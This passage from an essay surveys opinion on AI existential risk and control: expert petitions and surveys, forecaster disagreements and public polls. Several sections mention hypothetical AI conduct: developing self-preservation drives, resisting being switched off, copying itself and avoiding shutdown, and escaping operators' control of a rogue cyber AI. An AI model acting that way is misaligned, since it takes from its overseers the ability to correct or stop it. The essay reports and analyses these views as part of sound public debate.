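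In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns of a real risk that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow progress. They say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, much like the two states deciding whether to delegate to AI. This is useful testimony from people who work in the industry, but the signatures don't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

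Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees' median answer to nearly the same question as in the 2023 survey was between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such events are presumably more worried than most.

People who worry about AI can still forecast its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts of scores on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. That makes their views on the pace of progress more credible, but it doesn't test their views on who would win a struggle for power.

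Security professionals know more about that subject, and some have advised the leaders who would decide whether to delegate to AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports on a survey whose respondents included former US under-secretaries and retired senior officers. Most of them put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to lead the world in AI. In the full report, *AI and the Future of National Security*, only 28 per cent were somewhat confident that operators could regain control of a rogue AI built for cyber operations. About as many were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and most of the others said it would depend on how the system was set up. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, supported the survey, which may have influenced the choice of questions. The answers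 still suggest that leaders would be warned.

Experts also disagree about how many leaders would have to be careful. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, 46 per cent expected that only a few actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54 per cent expected that dozens of states and other groups would. A few governments could agree on restraint more easily. Dozens of developers would mean more rival AIs to oppose a dangerous one, but also more chances for somebody to be reckless.

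AI systems' answers vary much less than people's. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned experts, forecasters or surveys, so the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. Someone who asked several models could wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

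### Controllable tools or uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such different estimates. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, most of them academics, and found that their opinions formed two clusters. People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. People in the second cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than a tool, that will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

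The table gives average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
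| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups nearly agree on whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but they differ far more on whether people could switch it off. Their dispute is therefore more about whether people or AI would have control than about what AI would want, and the objection about rulers also concerns control. But Field did not ask whether leaders would hand over power in the first place. Someone could doubt that people would be able to switch AI off and still trust leaders never to need to.

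People in the "tool" cluster knew less about the arguments for concern. Across the whole sample, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, compared with 2 per cent for logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The more worried respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. Field concludes that people who want to explain AI safety should start with its basic concepts.

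This assumes that learning the arguments makes people worry, but worried people may also seek out the arguments. Believers in astrology know more of its vocabulary than astronomers do, and that is no evidence for astrology. LeCun has debated instrumental convergence with its leading defenders and still rejects their conclusion, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain every sceptic's view.

The sample also limits what these averages can show. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship. All the safety researchers' averages are whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

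### Bringing worried and sceptical forecasters together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether sceptics would change their minds about AI risk after discussing the arguments at length. The participants were 11 people who were worried about AI, all specialists in relevant fields, and 11 who were not, mainly "superforecasters", who have an exceptional record of predicting world events. They discussed each other's arguments and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

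The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said that even these small changes were not due to the discussion.

Moderate disagreements about several premises can produce a gap this large. Suppose catastrophe requires five things to be true. Someone who gives each a 75 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, arrives at about 24 per cent (0.75⁵). Someone who gives each a 25 per cent chance arrives at about 0.1 per cent. Their estimates differ by a factor of three at each step but by a factor of 243 for the conclusion. The participants did not necessarily reason this way, but the example shows why persuading someone of one premise may hardly change their overall estimate.

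The institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, identifies several sources of the gap. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in all relevant areas, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

The dispute therefore included the power of institutions, but only as part of this broader question of how society would respond. A government might keep all its authority and still act too late, or public pressure might make it act in time even if its leaders had done nothing to protect their own power.

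The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent testers that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that learning whether this had happened would close the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point. The specific disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to go on changing slowly, as it usually has, and wanted strong evidence before believing otherwise. The worried group doubted that past experience was a good guide to the arrival of something more intelligent than people.

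The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent and the worried group 40 per cent, as 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could eventually do great harm but doubted that it would wipe people out this century.

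### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64 per cent said it was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. In five national polls from 2026, each worded differently, between 55 and 77 per cent said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). About two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that people want to slow its development, not stop it.

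About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A US president who delegated important decisions to AI to keep up with China would therefore go against what most voters say they want. But polls taken in peacetime may be a poor guide to what voters would accept if they feared losing a war.

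Voters might also be willing to give an AI some of their politicians' power. In 2021 IE University in Spain published a survey asking 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI. Across the European countries, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, while 69 per cent of people in Britain and 60 per cent in the US were against. The question was hypothetical, and some respondents may only have been expressing discontent with politicians. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so most respondents had never had a long conversation with an AI.

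Distrust of politicians has not yet led many Americans to rely on AI in politics. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, but only 10 per cent had used AI or planned to use it to decide how to vote. People are less cautious in daily life, as the millions of accounts for personal agents show. Where voters despise their politicians, a leader could gain support by promising to hand decisions to a machine, as Rama did with Diella. The objection that rulers would guard their power assumes that giving some of it away would leave them worse off, but a promise like Rama's can help a leader win the next election.
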